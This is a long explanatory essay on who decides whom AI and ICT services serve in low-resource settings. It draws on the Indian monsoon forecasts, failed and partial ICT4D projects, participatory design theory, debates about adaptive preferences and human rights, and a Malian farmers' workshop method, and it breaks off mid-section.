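# Whose values and needs an AI system should serve: participatory design with communities in low-resource settings

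## What decides whom an AI system serves?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that produces predictions, recommendations, text or speech from patterns in data. Before it is built, someone has to choose the problem it will work on, the people it is for, the language it will use and what will count as success. Usually the companies, governments, foundations or university researchers that build or pay for the system make these choices, which is called top-down design. In participatory design, the people who will use the system or be affected by it take part in those decisions.

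The distinction matters most in low-resource settings, where electricity, internet, income, literacy or technical support is scarce enough to limit which technology can work. A developer in Amsterdam who misjudges local users will probably hear about it within days, but one who misjudges a village in Burkina Faso may find out only after the project money has run out. Much of the experience with such mistakes comes from ICT4D (information and communication technology for development), the field of technology projects in poorer regions. According to *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (2025), ICT4D projects fail more often than they succeed, and the failure rate has changed little over time.

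### Values, needs and requirements

A value is something that a person or group considers important and uses to rank one outcome above another, such as a secure harvest above a large one. A need is a lack that somebody feels. *Developing ICT Services in a Low-Resource Development Context* (Bon, Akkermans and Gordijn, 2016), which draws on years of fieldwork in Ghana, Mali and Burkina Faso, uses a marketing textbook's definition of needs as "states of felt deprivation of some basic satisfaction". It distinguishes needs from requirements, which state what a planned system must do or how well it must do it.

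Needs come before requirements. A farmer who cannot tell whether the rains have set in for good has a need even if nobody has thought of a weather service. The requirement "play yesterday's rainfall as a spoken message in Bambara" (Mali's most widely spoken language) describes a telephone service rather than the farmer, and makes sense only once somebody has decided on such a service. The same need could have led to a village rain gauge, a radio bulletin or crop insurance. A developer who starts by listing requirements has passed over those alternatives, perhaps without noticing. Values determine both which need is most pressing and which remedy is worth its price.

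### Where values enter a weather service

Weather forecasting is a useful case because it looks like a matter of physics alone. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would reach them. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scientists behind the programme compared the available models. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scientists turned the models' output into forecasts farmers could use.

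The scientists first had to choose what to forecast. The India Meteorological Department already forecast the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip, and did it well, but that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere. The scientists chose to forecast local onset, which they defined as the first wet spell that no long dry spell soon follows, because seeds that germinate in a false start may die. A definition based on continental winds would have made the models look more accurate, but farmers plant by the rain. In forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most of the models beat the historical average by three to four days on the winds and by only about two days on local rain.

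The choice of data also affects whom an AI system serves. Most AI weather models learn about rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather with known weaknesses on rain. Masiwal and colleagues could check the models against Indian rain gauges, with test forecasts reaching back to 1965. A country with few rainfall records has less to check a model against, so it is less protected from one that works badly there.

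The objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, also helps decide whom a system serves. For these models it is typically the error over the whole globe, on time scales shorter than a day. That objective does not specifically reward a model for finding the right week to sow in central India.

Language and channel determine who gets the forecast. A text message is useful to people who have a phone and can read, or who live with someone who can. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the non-profit led message design and testing with farmers. In rural Mali, farmers thought daily rainfall figures would be useful if they came as a voice message in a local language. Bon and colleagues put adult literacy there below 35 percent, so the same forecast sent as text would not have reached most of these farmers.

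Values are probably easiest to overlook in the choice of how to measure success. An average error counts a forecast ten days too early the same as one ten days too late. But a farmer without savings who plants far too early can lose the crop, so Masiwal and colleagues counted false alarms separately. The choice of baseline also matters. Forecasters often compare a model with the historical record. Around 18 degrees north, on 26 June, that record gives a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the coming week, because in most years they have already started. A farmer looking at a dry field knows that this year they have not. Aitken and colleagues built that knowledge into their baseline, which raised the chance to 42 percent. (By Bayes' rule, this is 9 percent divided by the chance that the rains have not started by that date, which must be about 21 percent.) Against this stricter baseline,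 the AI models alone were not good enough at longer range, and the scientists sent out forecasts that blended the models with the baseline.

The forecasters also sent farmers probabilities rather than instructions. A 30 percent risk of a false start may be too high for a family that lives off its field but acceptable to one that also earns a wage, and the forecaster doesn't know which situation a family is in. For the same reason, Aitken and colleagues argue against judging the forecasts by one season's yields or profits. A cautious farmer may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less on average and be better off for the security. They propose checking whether farmers change their decisions, which assumes that farmers understood the message.

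The last factor is ownership, meaning who can run, alter or stop the service. The ministry controlled the Indian programme, which used one model from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Many AI weather models are open and need so little computing power that a weather agency without a supercomputer can produce its own forecasts. Outsiders cannot even test a closed model properly. Masiwal and colleagues had only three years of usable forecasts for the one non-public model in their comparison.

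### How an assumption picks the beneficiaries

The scientists who worked on the monsoon forecasts, most of them at universities in the United States, examined their assumptions one by one. Bon and colleagues describe two projects in which they think the designers did not examine their assumptions this way.

In 2010, Daraja, a small Tanzanian organisation, launched Maji Matone ("water drops"), a project that asked villagers to report broken pumps and wells by text message. Nearly half of the country's rural waterpoints were out of order. The reports would go to the local authorities, and radio stations would follow up on how the authorities responded. Daraja expected 3,000 messages in the pilot but received 53.

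Bon and colleagues give two reasons for the failure: mobile coverage was poor, and the women and children who fetched the water did not own phones. Their source is Barnett's *Failed ICT development projects* (2012). Barnett, who had heard Daraja's founder, Ben Taylor, speak about the failure, adds that relations between villagers and officials were delicate and that people were reluctant to report on their government. Bon and colleagues omit this reason, which matters because better coverage and borrowed phones would not have reduced that reluctance. Daraja had designed for people who had a phone and a signal and were willing to complain about officials, and those who fetched the water were among the least likely to fit that description.

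In his own article, Taylor recalls that the project drew press coverage and conference invitations before it had started, partly because it offered "citizens' participation". Villagers were to participate by sending in reports, within a scheme that Daraja had thought up. Bon and colleagues are confident that a proper analysis would have exposed the problems. Taylor had heard much the same from critics, and answered that everything is obvious in hindsight. Daraja did find the causes of the failure by investigating, but only afterwards, and nobody tested whether asking villagers first would have saved the project.

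In Rwanda, the government opened thirty rural telecentres, public rooms with computers, internet access and printing. Bon and colleagues present them as failing to reach the people they were meant for, because 70 to 90 percent of the rural population spoke only Kinyarwanda, adult literacy was around 50 percent, and the software depended on text. The field study they cite, *The Role of Telecentres in Promoting Socio-Economic Development in Rwanda* (Buhigiro, 2012), is much more favourable. Buhigiro interviewed 18 managers and users at six of the thirty centres, and they described real gains. One farmer who had known nothing about computers took a course and now looked up potato and rice prices online. Managers at three centres said their buildings were too small for the number of people who came.

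The telecentres did reach people, but they were hardly a cross-section of rural Rwanda. The centres were in district towns, where there was electricity, while most of the population lived far away. The computer courses were in English. The centre in Gicumbi had 42 computers for a district of about 364,000 people. Buhigiro spoke only to managers and users, so we cannot tell from the study how many people never came, or whether they would have wanted to. Most likely, the telecentres served Rwandans who could read, knew some English and lived near town, and served many of them quite well.

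With AI, such assumptions can also be built into the training data, where they are harder to see. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, describes a trial by Google researchers in Thai clinics of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The system had learned from high-quality images and could not handle the poorer ones the clinics produced. Overstretched nurses had to take more photographs, and each visit took longer. The choice of training images therefore made patients wait longer at clinics without a good screening room, although nobody had decided that they should.

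### From Scandinavian workplaces to AI

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when trade unions and allied researchers wanted workers to have a say over the computers that would change their jobs. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton describe how designers and workers built prototypes together, because workers knew things about their work that the usual design methods overlooked. Rural development had its own movement, participatory rural appraisal, which spread through aid organisations from the late 1980s. In this approach, villagers map, rank and discuss their own circumstances, whereas earlier surveys had asked them questions chosen by outsiders. Bon and colleagues list it among their methods.

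*Participatory AI?* (Young, 2025) traces participatory work on AI to several traditions with different aims. In participatory action research, researchers and a community try to change a situation and learn from the attempt. This approach gives the people most affected more say in decisions and tends to produce small, tailored systems. The Scandinavian tradition has shifted from empowering workers towards improving products, which suits technology companies better. Citizens' assemblies, which come from political philosophy, bring together a random sample of the public, including many people with little at stake, to deliberate. The term "participatory" can therefore describe both adapting a finished chatbot to a new culture and asking whether anybody wants a chatbot.

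*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) named the recent surge of interest in participatory AI design and tried to organize it using a scale of four modes, which differ in how much participants decide. The farming examples in the table are illustrations.

| Mode | What participants do | In a weather service for farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give opinions or preferences, which the designers then interpret | Farmers tell the designers which wording of a forecast they understand |
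| Include | Discuss options that others have drawn up | Farmers debate which service on a funder's list should come first |
| Collaborate | Create possible designs together with the designers | Farmers and engineers draft and try out versions of the service |
| Own | Shape the process and decide its outcome | A farmers' organisation decides whether it wants a forecasting service at all |

This scale descends from the ladder of citizen participation, which Sherry Arnstein published in 1969 to describe public planning. The ladder's lowest rungs involve no real participation, and its top rung is citizen control. Arnstein argued that participation changes nothing unless it redistributes power. Delgado and colleagues are more cautious, offering their scale as a description without claiming that every project should aim for ownership. Community-led design, in which the community has the final say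 and can refuse, belongs at the "own" end. A project can also sit at different points on the scale for different decisions. The monsoon forecasters consulted farmers about the messages, but relied on earlier research rather than a vote when they chose to predict monsoon onset.

Most participatory AI projects consult participants but give them little control over the system. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers on projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence things like the type of model, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let participants rule out AI, partly because the search looked for papers about designing AI systems and would have missed communities that turned one down. There is also little evidence from the places where the need is greatest. Only seven of the 95 projects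 that Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed were in Africa, and their searches in English and Spanish would tend to miss work written up in French in Mali or Burkina Faso.

### Why top-down design is the norm

People involve communities in design because they expect a better product, or because they believe those affected have a right to a say. Most organisations don't involve communities much, and they have serious reasons not to.

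Once a model exists, serving another million people costs little, and Young observes that both firms and governments tend to centralise decisions and deploy a single system widely. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) sets out a plan to spend $60 million on bringing AI-powered forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, which is 60 cents per farmer if the plan meets its target. Workshops need not add much to the cost per farmer, because a design team pays for them once rather than for each user. But the team can reuse one community's answers only where they fit the next, and has to consult people again where languages, crops and risks differ.

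Expertise is another reason. Farmers know when a false start to the rains would ruin them, but they cannot tell that a model's probabilities are too high or work out how to correct them. Masiwal and colleagues found this problem in most of the models they tested. People also find it hard to ask for a service they do not know is possible, and Bon and colleagues met this difficulty often enough that they used demonstrations to address it.

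Time pressure also affects whom an AI system serves. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, many of whom wanted to give participants more power but were limited by company targets, publication deadlines and semester-long courses. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", one of them admitted, adding that this was better than nothing. The same person pointed out that participants have their own lives and cannot sit in on every decision.

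In aid projects, whom a system serves also depends on who pays. In commercial work, the client pays and can object. Bon and colleagues note that in ICT4D a donor pays, and that donors' goals tend to be general (wider access to technology) while users' goals are specific (announcing a meeting without having to travel). Taylor makes a related comparison with business, where managers soon drop a product that nobody buys. A donor-funded project gets no such clear signal and can continue for years while its intended users stay away.

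## Why should users' values count, and when should they not prevail?

The two usual reasons for involving communities are that it improves the product and that they have a right to a say. People often give these reasons together, but they need different kinds of support. *Participatory AI*, by Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, reports that the Scandinavian movement held that workers had a democratic right to shape their tools. It also reports that workers who had this influence resisted new technology less.

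Outcomes can refute the claim that participation leads to better answers. If farmers do no better with a service they helped design than with one from a ministry, the claim is false for that service. But that result would not refute the claim that designers owe people a say, just as a town doesn't lose its right to vote because it elected a poor mayor. Only a moral argument can refute this second claim, for example by showing that it has absurd consequences or that another duty outweighs it.

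### Users know things that designers do not

One common argument is purely practical:

1. A system works only if it fits local facts, such as who holds the phone and what language that person speaks.
2. Users know many of these facts, and designers from elsewhere do not.
3. Designers learn them best by involving users in the design.
4. So designers who want a working system should involve users.

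The first two premises are hard to dispute. In *Decolonizing Technology and Society* (2022), Bon and co-authors describe a platform for trading cereal seed that Mali's national smallholder organisation, AOPP, had asked for. The developers built a website, but the first evaluation showed that they had overlooked local requirements. They then worked more closely with the farmers to redesign it as a telephone service in spoken Bambara. The farmers' own organisation had requested the platform, so asking people at the start what they want was evidently not enough to reveal those requirements. Peter Dorward, a climate services researcher, similarly says in PreventionWeb's *What are we learning about how to build effective climate services?* that working closely with users often shows they need something other than what the experts assumed.

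The third premise is weaker. An anthropologist who spends a season in a village can learn who owns the oxen without giving anyone there a say in the design. *Really effective (for 15% of the men)*, a study of Mali's weather advisories for farmers, calls for "careful social scientific investigation into user needs", and people can be studied this way without deciding anything. If knowledge is the only reason to involve users, designers can also stop involving them once they have it. So the argument supports consulting people more than it supports giving them a vote or a veto.

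### A say for everyone a decision affects

The best-known argument that people are owed a say comes from democratic theory:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. Decisions about an AI system affect the people who use it or live with its results.
3. So these people should be able to influence those decisions.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian. The political scientist Robert Dahl's influential modern wording covers everyone affected by a government's decisions. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he quickly saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results mattered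 so much to their country. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this kind of consequence and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them.

The principle does not require a worldwide ballot on a village phone service. Fung and Gray list weaker kinds of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak at a council or a rule that decision makers must review the effects on other people. Influence can also be proportional to a person's stake, so that a farmer whose harvest depends on a forecast has more say than the shopkeeper who sells the seed. Dahl's wording would not cover a software company or a charity, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to such organisations.

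It is less clear why being affected by a decision should give anyone a right to a say in it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines five possible reasons (protecting people's interests, self-government, welfare, equal relations and fairness) and rejects them all. It concludes that we should withhold belief in the principle, look for a better reason, or both. Fung and Gray describe using the principle as a tripwire, a modest use that probably survives this criticism. When a decision harms people who had no way to influence it, somebody should find out whether an injustice has occurred, even if a different principle explains the wrong.

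The principle also applies to people who never use the system. In the Thai eye clinics, the nurses were the users but the patients waited longer, so a workshop with only nurses would have left out people the system affected. In a farming household, one man may receive the forecast, but what everyone else eats depends on what he plants. If being affected gives users a say, it gives these people a say too, which limits what users can demand at their expense.

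### Imposed technology and colonial relations

A third argument starts from history:

1. Colonial rule put decisions about people's lives into foreign hands and created inequalities that outlasted it.
2. Digital technology that rich countries build and control continues those inequalities.
3. Continuing them wrongs the people on the losing side.
4. So people in the regions concerned should help to create the technology they use.

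*Decolonizing Technology and Society* describes a pattern it calls "digital coloniality". Data centres are concentrated in wealthy countries, much of the profit goes to large technology firms, and private companies control what people can install on their phones. In Argentina, the companies give universities free digital services and get market share, tax savings and political influence in return. Even when nobody forces people to accept such offers, they may join a standard that harms them, because refusing one that nearly everyone uses means isolation. The paper bases this argument on David Grewal's idea of network power. Wide adoption is therefore poor evidence that people wanted the technology on those terms.

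The second premise still needs care, because dependence alone does not show that a relationship is colonial. Much of Europe also depends on American software. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term "Global South". They found that the term tends to lump together countries with very different degrees of power and suggests that technology flows only from rich countries outwards. They also cite earlier work that describes China's export of surveillance technology as exploitation of one Southern country by another, and India's Aadhaar identity database as exploitation by a country's own elite.

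Colonial history mainly shows who should not be deciding, so it doesn't fully support the co-authors' conclusion. A national government that takes over design from foreign firms has ended foreign control, but may still decide everything for its villages. An Indian ministry controlled India's monsoon programme, for example, and that alone gave farmers no say in it. The co-authors go further and propose that people from poor regions become co-researchers and co-designers, as in Tibaŋsim, a service in five communities in Ghana where residents supply the farming information that others hear by phone or radio. The case for going that far has to come from one of the other arguments.

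It also leaves open whose values should replace the foreign ones. Eke and Reyes Cruz report in *Decolonising AI* that some participants in a 2024 Nottingham workshop wanted AI systems to embed all the relevant values of the society they are built for. In any society, some of those values conflict.

### Fair procedures where people disagree

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from this conflict. The paper is about value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

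1. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about what is valuable, and evidence and reasoning will not bring them to agree.
2. Anyone who builds one set of beliefs into a technology imposes it on those who disagree.
3. A fair procedure can settle on principles without such imposition.
4. So a fair procedure should select the values, rather than whoever feels sure of being right.

Gabriel considers three procedures. People can look for principles that they already share, though for different reasons, and human rights are the main candidate. They can ask what they would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Or they can discuss and vote. A vote gives the result a legitimacy that a merely sensible decision lacks, because people have actually endorsed it, but not if participants can only approve what a funder has already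 decided.

Gabriel writes mostly about powerful AI and accepts that legitimacy may matter less for weaker systems. A recorded rainfall message needs fewer formalities than a system that decides who gets food aid.

Voting also has a mathematical problem. Suppose that three farmers rank three possible services:

- Farmer A prefers weather to prices, and prices to animal health.
- Farmer B prefers prices to animal health, and animal health to weather.
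- Farmer C prefers animal health to weather, and weather to prices.

Weather beats prices, prices beat animal health, and animal health beats weather, each by two votes to one. If the meeting first votes between weather and prices and then puts the winner up against animal health, animal health wins. If it starts with prices against animal health, weather wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions in every case. Gabriel follows the economist Amartya Sen in holding that no perfect system exists and that designing a voting rule is an art. That seems right, but it means that what "the village" wants depends partly on how somebody ran the meeting.

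### Ubuntu and whom it speaks for

These procedures treat people as free and equal individuals with separate opinions. Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa, starts instead from relationships and holds that "a person is a person through other persons". Gabriel mentions it as one possible basis for aligning AI, citing Thaddeus Metz and Sabelo Mhlambi. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, turned the idea into the moral principle that an act is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. Harmony in this sense requires people to identify with each other and care about each other's good. Mhlambi applies the idea to AI, extending respect for relationships to those that technology mediates. A designer who took this seriously would ask how a service affects the ties between people as well as what each user prefers.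 For instance, a private price line might help one farmer but undermine a group that sells its grain together.

Scholars disagree about whether ubuntu represents the values of Africa as a whole. The word comes from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa and whose speakers live thousands of kilometres from Ghana, Mali and Burkina Faso. Metz claims only that the moral judgements behind the theory are widespread south of the Sahara, not that every African shares them. In 2013, Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that ubuntu had become a project of South Africa's new elite. Metz replied that an ethical theory can be sound however politicians use its name.

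West African philosophers also disagree about how much authority a community has. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become persons through their community. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian who wrote on Akan thought, answered that people are social by nature but also have rights and can question what their community tells them. An outsider who defends a local custom by appealing to "African values" is therefore taking a side in an argument among Africans.

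### Wants, needs and adaptive preferences

People who are used to having little may not ask for much. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has lived with misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to deprivation and no longer wants what seems out of reach. Designers who faithfully record such preferences in a workshop may build a service that leaves people no better off.

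Needs seem a better basis for design than wants, but that depends on what counts as a need. Bon and colleagues' textbook definition, "states of felt deprivation", can miss people who have adapted to deprivation, because they may not feel deprived. The capability approach, developed by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, avoids this problem by focusing on capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something, such as to stay healthy or get an education. A woman who can't get a phone lacks an opportunity that a woman who could get one but doesn't want it still has. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains that capability theorists consider people entitled to certain capabilities even if they are satisfied without them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that any defence of universal norms has to treat some of the things people desire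 as more central than others. Clean water would then outrank football results even if more villagers asked for the results. But the approach doesn't settle whether water should come before schooling in a particular village, or whether a phone service would help with either, so designers still have to ask the villagers.

If aid workers are allowed to discount what people say, they can justify almost anything. The philosopher Serene Khader tried to remove this danger in a 2011 book, which *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that hinder flourishing, and if the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Having such a preference does not make someone irrational. Khader argues that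 outsiders should bring only a vague, minimal idea of a good life and work out the rest with the people concerned. Khader answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that those people help define both the aim and the means, and the charge of cultural imperialism by arguing that the minimal idea belongs to no one culture.

Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and Mali's weather advisories show how easily a designer could make them. weADAPT's *Assessing Mali's L'agence Nationale De La Météorologie's (Mali Meteo) Agrometeorological Advisory Program* presents an assessment by Edward Carr and colleagues, who found that in most communities fewer than 20 percent of those with access used the advisories. Women used them less than half as often as men, and usually not at all. The main factor seemed to be access to draught animals and equipment, without which a farmer cannot act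 on the advice. A woman who says that she has no use for a forecast may therefore be right, and a designer who concluded that she had lost interest in improving her harvest would be mistaking a lack of equipment for a lack of motivation. A second mistake is to read a forced trade-off as a preference, for example if she gives up a phone to keep the peace at home. The third is to see an unfamiliar way of living as a deprived one.

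The reviewer of Khader's book asks why a preference should be called adaptive if the choice is reasonable in bad conditions, rather than blaming the conditions. The philosopher Harriet Baber similarly argues that poor women choose rationally among bad options. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* argues that neither Baber's account nor Nussbaum's explains why some women still prefer subordination after a loan has given them means of their own. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer flourishing are difficult cases for her theory. Designers can make some progress without settling this dispute by giving people a working version of the service and the means to act on it. If a woman then uses it, her earlier indifference probably came from her circumstances. Otherwise, designers have more to discuss with her.

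Some needs don't come up when people say what they want, or in design workshops, because only experts can detect them. Diabetic retinopathy can damage the eye before the patient notices anything, so patients may never ask for screening. Experts are right to raise such a need without being asked, but that doesn't entitle them to make every later decision. In the Thai clinics, knowledge of the disease was not enough to make the system work well. Once patients know about the risk, they can weigh it against the burden of a day at the clinic. The case for overruling them is stronger with an infectious disease, because a refusal also endangers other people.

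### When local norms conflict with human rights

In December 2025 a meeting of the Chaudhary community in Rajasthan, India, decided to ban young women and daughters-in-law in 15 villages from using phones with cameras. According to The Week's *Rajasthan Village panchayat bans daughters-in-law young women from using phones with cameras* (2025), they could keep simple keypad phones but could not take a phone to public functions or a neighbour's house. National Herald's *Rajasthan* reports that the elders withdrew the ban within days, after opposition. The elders said they had wanted to protect children from screen addiction and had been misunderstood. A designer who treated the first announcement as a statement of the community's values would have built a system around a rule that never came into force.

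Even if the ban had been popular, that might not have justified it. Gabriel argues that wide support within a society is not enough to make an oppressive practice acceptable, and that designers may have to build in constraints against such practices. Human rights are the natural source of these constraints, because people have justified those rights from within African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions.

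Critics can reply that supposedly universal agreement is often agreement among rich countries. This is partly true of AI ethics codes. Gabriel cites a review of 84 such documents which found that they converged on principles such as fairness and privacy, but that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Human rights have broader support, but they mainly concern what states owe to individuals and don't give designers precise instructions. Rights against violence are widely accepted but give little guidance on who should receive a forecast, and fewer people accept the rights to goods and services that give more.

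### A service that only household heads may control

In a hypothetical case, a village meeting in southern Mali asks for a telephone service with rainfall forecasts and planting advice. The meeting wants only male household heads to register the phones, choose the crops and decide who else may call. Some women who farm their own plots are present, but custom does not let them speak.

| Position | What a designer who holds it would do |
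|---|---|
| Users know facts that designers lack | Learn from men and women who farms what, then build whichever version works best, possibly the men's |
| Everyone affected should have a say | Refuse to treat the request as the village's until women and younger men have had some influence on it |
| Imposed technology continues colonial relations | Hesitate to overrule the meeting from abroad, and look for Malian women's groups to work with |
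| A fair procedure gives legitimacy | Hold the meeting again with women voting, or reject the rule because nobody behind a veil of ignorance would risk it |
| Ubuntu, in Metz's version | Look for an arrangement that both sexes can accept, without mistaking the women's silence for harmony |
| The capability approach | Make sure that women can get the forecasts and act on them, even if they have not asked |
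| Khader's deliberative approach | Ask the women what they want and what stands in their way before judging their silence |
| Universal human rights | Refuse to build in the exclusion, however many people support it |

There is a serious case for accepting the men's terms. *Really effective (for 15% of the men)* explains that Mali's advisory programme began during a severe drought in the late 1970s and early 1980s, to grow more food quickly. It targeted senior men with their own equipment because they could change their planting fastest, and it achieved its aim. It came to look like a failure only later, when donors wanted to reach more people. In a famine, a service that a few well-equipped men can use immediately may be the right one to build first.

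That is a reason to serve the men first, but the men at the meeting also want to decide who else may call. A forecast does not run out, so when a woman hears it, her husband loses only his control over whether she does. Gabriel notes that some preferences concern how other people live, and that counting them automatically can restrict those people's freedom. The men's wish for a forecast concerns their own fields and deserves full weight, but their wish to control access concerns other people's lives, and a majority at the meeting does not make it binding on the women. Of the positions in the table, only the worry about foreign interference seriously favours giving in to that wish, and this worry is much weaker if Malian women themselves object to the restriction.

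Designers also have to decide how to refuse, because the women will still be in the village after the designers leave. weADAPT warns that the wealthiest men are unlikely to welcome a challenge to their authority. Carr and colleagues recommend checking a planned service with farmers of different wealth, gender and seniority to find out who would gain or lose from it. They also suggest looking for women who already farm in ways that custom discourages, and building on what those women do. CGIAR's *Making climate information services more accessible and useful for women farmers* recommends involving women from the outset and covering the crops they grow, which the men in this village might well leave out.

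So the designers should speak to the women separately, and perhaps broadcast the forecasts on local radio, where no household head can control who listens. If the women have tried a working service and still prefer to leave it to their husbands, nobody should force it on them. But the line can stay open in case they change their minds, since keeping it open costs almost nothing.

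## How do a community's needs become a design?

Designers who accept that users should have a say still need a way to get from a conversation in a village to a working service. Bon and colleagues developed one during their West African fieldwork between 2009 and 2016. Their method has five parts:

1. Context analysis. The developers visit the place to learn how people live, what they can afford and which technology works there.
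2. Needs assessment. Users and developers list problems, look for solutions and choose some to pursue.
3. Use case and requirements analysis. They describe who would use each chosen service, for what purpose and in what steps, and then list what it has to do.
4. Development, testing and deployment. The developers build a prototype, watch users try it and improve it.
5. Sustainability assessment. The team estimates whether the service can keep running once the project money ends.

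The team goes back and forth between these parts. A test may reveal a requirement that nobody had mentioned, and a cost estimate may send everyone back to look for a cheaper solution. In the opposite approach, which software developers call the waterfall model, each stage has to be complete before the next begins. Bon and colleagues think this model still dominates aid projects, where funders ask for goals and activities in advance.

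The researchers call their method ICT4D 3.0, partly in answer to "ICT4D 2.0", a 2008 essay by Richard Heeks. Heeks argued that even in the poorest countries more than half of adults can read, so nearly every community has somebody who can pass on written information. Bon and colleagues object that such averages hide lower literacy among women and in villages, where most poor people live. In Ghana, for example, about 77 percent of people can read, but fewer than 30 percent can in the rural north, according to *Mr. Meteo* (Dittoh, de Boer and colleagues, 2020). Heeks's point about go-betweens holds up better, because several of the researchers' services had a literate person at one end, such as an NGO worker or a radio journalist.

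### Learning how people live

In September 2009 the team visited Ranawa, a farming village of 2,300 people in Burkina Faso. They talked with the chief and twelve villagers, while staff of a local NGO, Réseau MARP, translated between French and Mooré, the local language. The village had no electricity, but up to 98 percent of households used mobile phones, typically spending the equivalent of 2 to 10 euros a month. One man ran a business charging phones from a motorcycle battery. The villagers said they would accept extra costs for new technology only if it brought real advantages.

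Given these facts, a service for Ranawa had to work without the internet, use spoken Mooré and cost little more than people already spent on calls. A developer in Amsterdam could have guessed some of this, but probably not that people with no electricity would consider a phone essential.

The researchers chose the village themselves. Its farmers were already bringing trees back to their fields by cheap local methods, and the researchers thought better communication could help such methods spread. At this stage, Bon and colleagues let the community decide only whether to take part, and they insist that work should continue only if people are interested. But few villages are likely to refuse, because they lose little by listening to visitors who may bring something useful.

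Context analysis can also reveal needs that the team cannot meet. One researcher who stayed a month in a Ghanaian village saw how much of each day people spent walking to a distant well. Software developers can do little about the distance to a well, so in the next part of the method they look mainly for needs that better information or communication could meet.

### Four days in Bamako

AOPP, the Malian farmers' organisation, brings together 240 smaller organisations with more than 40,000 members. In 2015 and 2016 it held a series of workshops with the researchers in Bamako, the capital. The first, in October 2015, lasted four days. Fifteen farmers came, some from as far away as Timbuktu and Gao, and met a team of six developers. Potential service providers also attended, including a specialist from a small Malian ICT firm.

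The developers first demonstrated voice systems in African languages and a digital weather station that could collect and pass on rainfall figures. Then the farmers split into three groups and listed what kept them from getting information. (The method calls for groups of five or six, each with at least one person who can write.) Their answers fell into five areas: crops, livestock, fishing, agroforestry and running AOPP itself. As each group presented its list, a moderator tried to find out who was involved in each problem and what they were trying to achieve.

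Everyone spent the third day in the field, where the developers asked the farmers how they currently worked and what problems they ran into. One problem was selling seed. A Malian research institute supplies basic seed to specialised farmers, who multiply it into certified seed and sell it. Many of these farmers could not read and had neither computers nor internet, so they had trouble finding buyers. Farmers and buyers needed somewhere to announce what seed they had for sale or wanted to buy.

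The workshop produced four ideas:

- a service for the seed market
- a service for people who raise animals
- a system to help AOPP manage its own information
- a rain and weather service, which participants named Waati Kunafunni, Bambara for "weather information"

The farmers would probably have produced a different list if the developers had asked a broader question. People asked what keeps them from getting information are unlikely to mention ploughs or credit. The weather service also came up only after the farmers had seen the weather station.

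Farmers and developers then chose together which ideas to develop. They ranked the ideas by usefulness to farmers and weighed this against technical difficulty, development time and the cost of running the service in Mali. This is collaboration on Delgado and colleagues' scale. But the farmers knew more about usefulness and the developers more about feasibility, and Bon and colleagues give no rule for cases where the two conflict. The developers probably had a veto in practice, because a farmer can hardly contradict a developer who says that something would take too long to build.

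The seed idea seems to have become the trading platform that developers first built as a website and later had to redesign as a telephone service. If so, the farmers had explained the problem in time. The team knew from the workshop that many seed producers could not read or go online, but that knowledge did not carry over into the first design.

### From a complaint to a specification

To prevent such losses, Bon and colleagues write up each idea in a standard format while memories are fresh. Their worked example is Tabale, a voice-message service that predates the AOPP workshops. The idea came from Amadou Tangara, who had no background in ICT. He worked in Tominian for Sahel Eco, a Malian NGO with 11 employees.

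Tangara's user story (a short account of a task and what makes it difficult) was about inviting farmers from remote villages to the workshops Sahel Eco often held. The farmers had mobile phones but did not use text messages. Some spoke French, but others spoke only Bambara or Bomu. Inviting them took at least 25 separate phone calls. Tangara asked whether the developers could build a tool to send the whole group a spoken message in several languages.

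The format starts with a name and a summary of the idea. Local users chose the name Tabale, after the village king's drum, which a messenger on horseback would beat to call people together. Next come the actors, meaning everyone who has a part in the service, and what each of them does:

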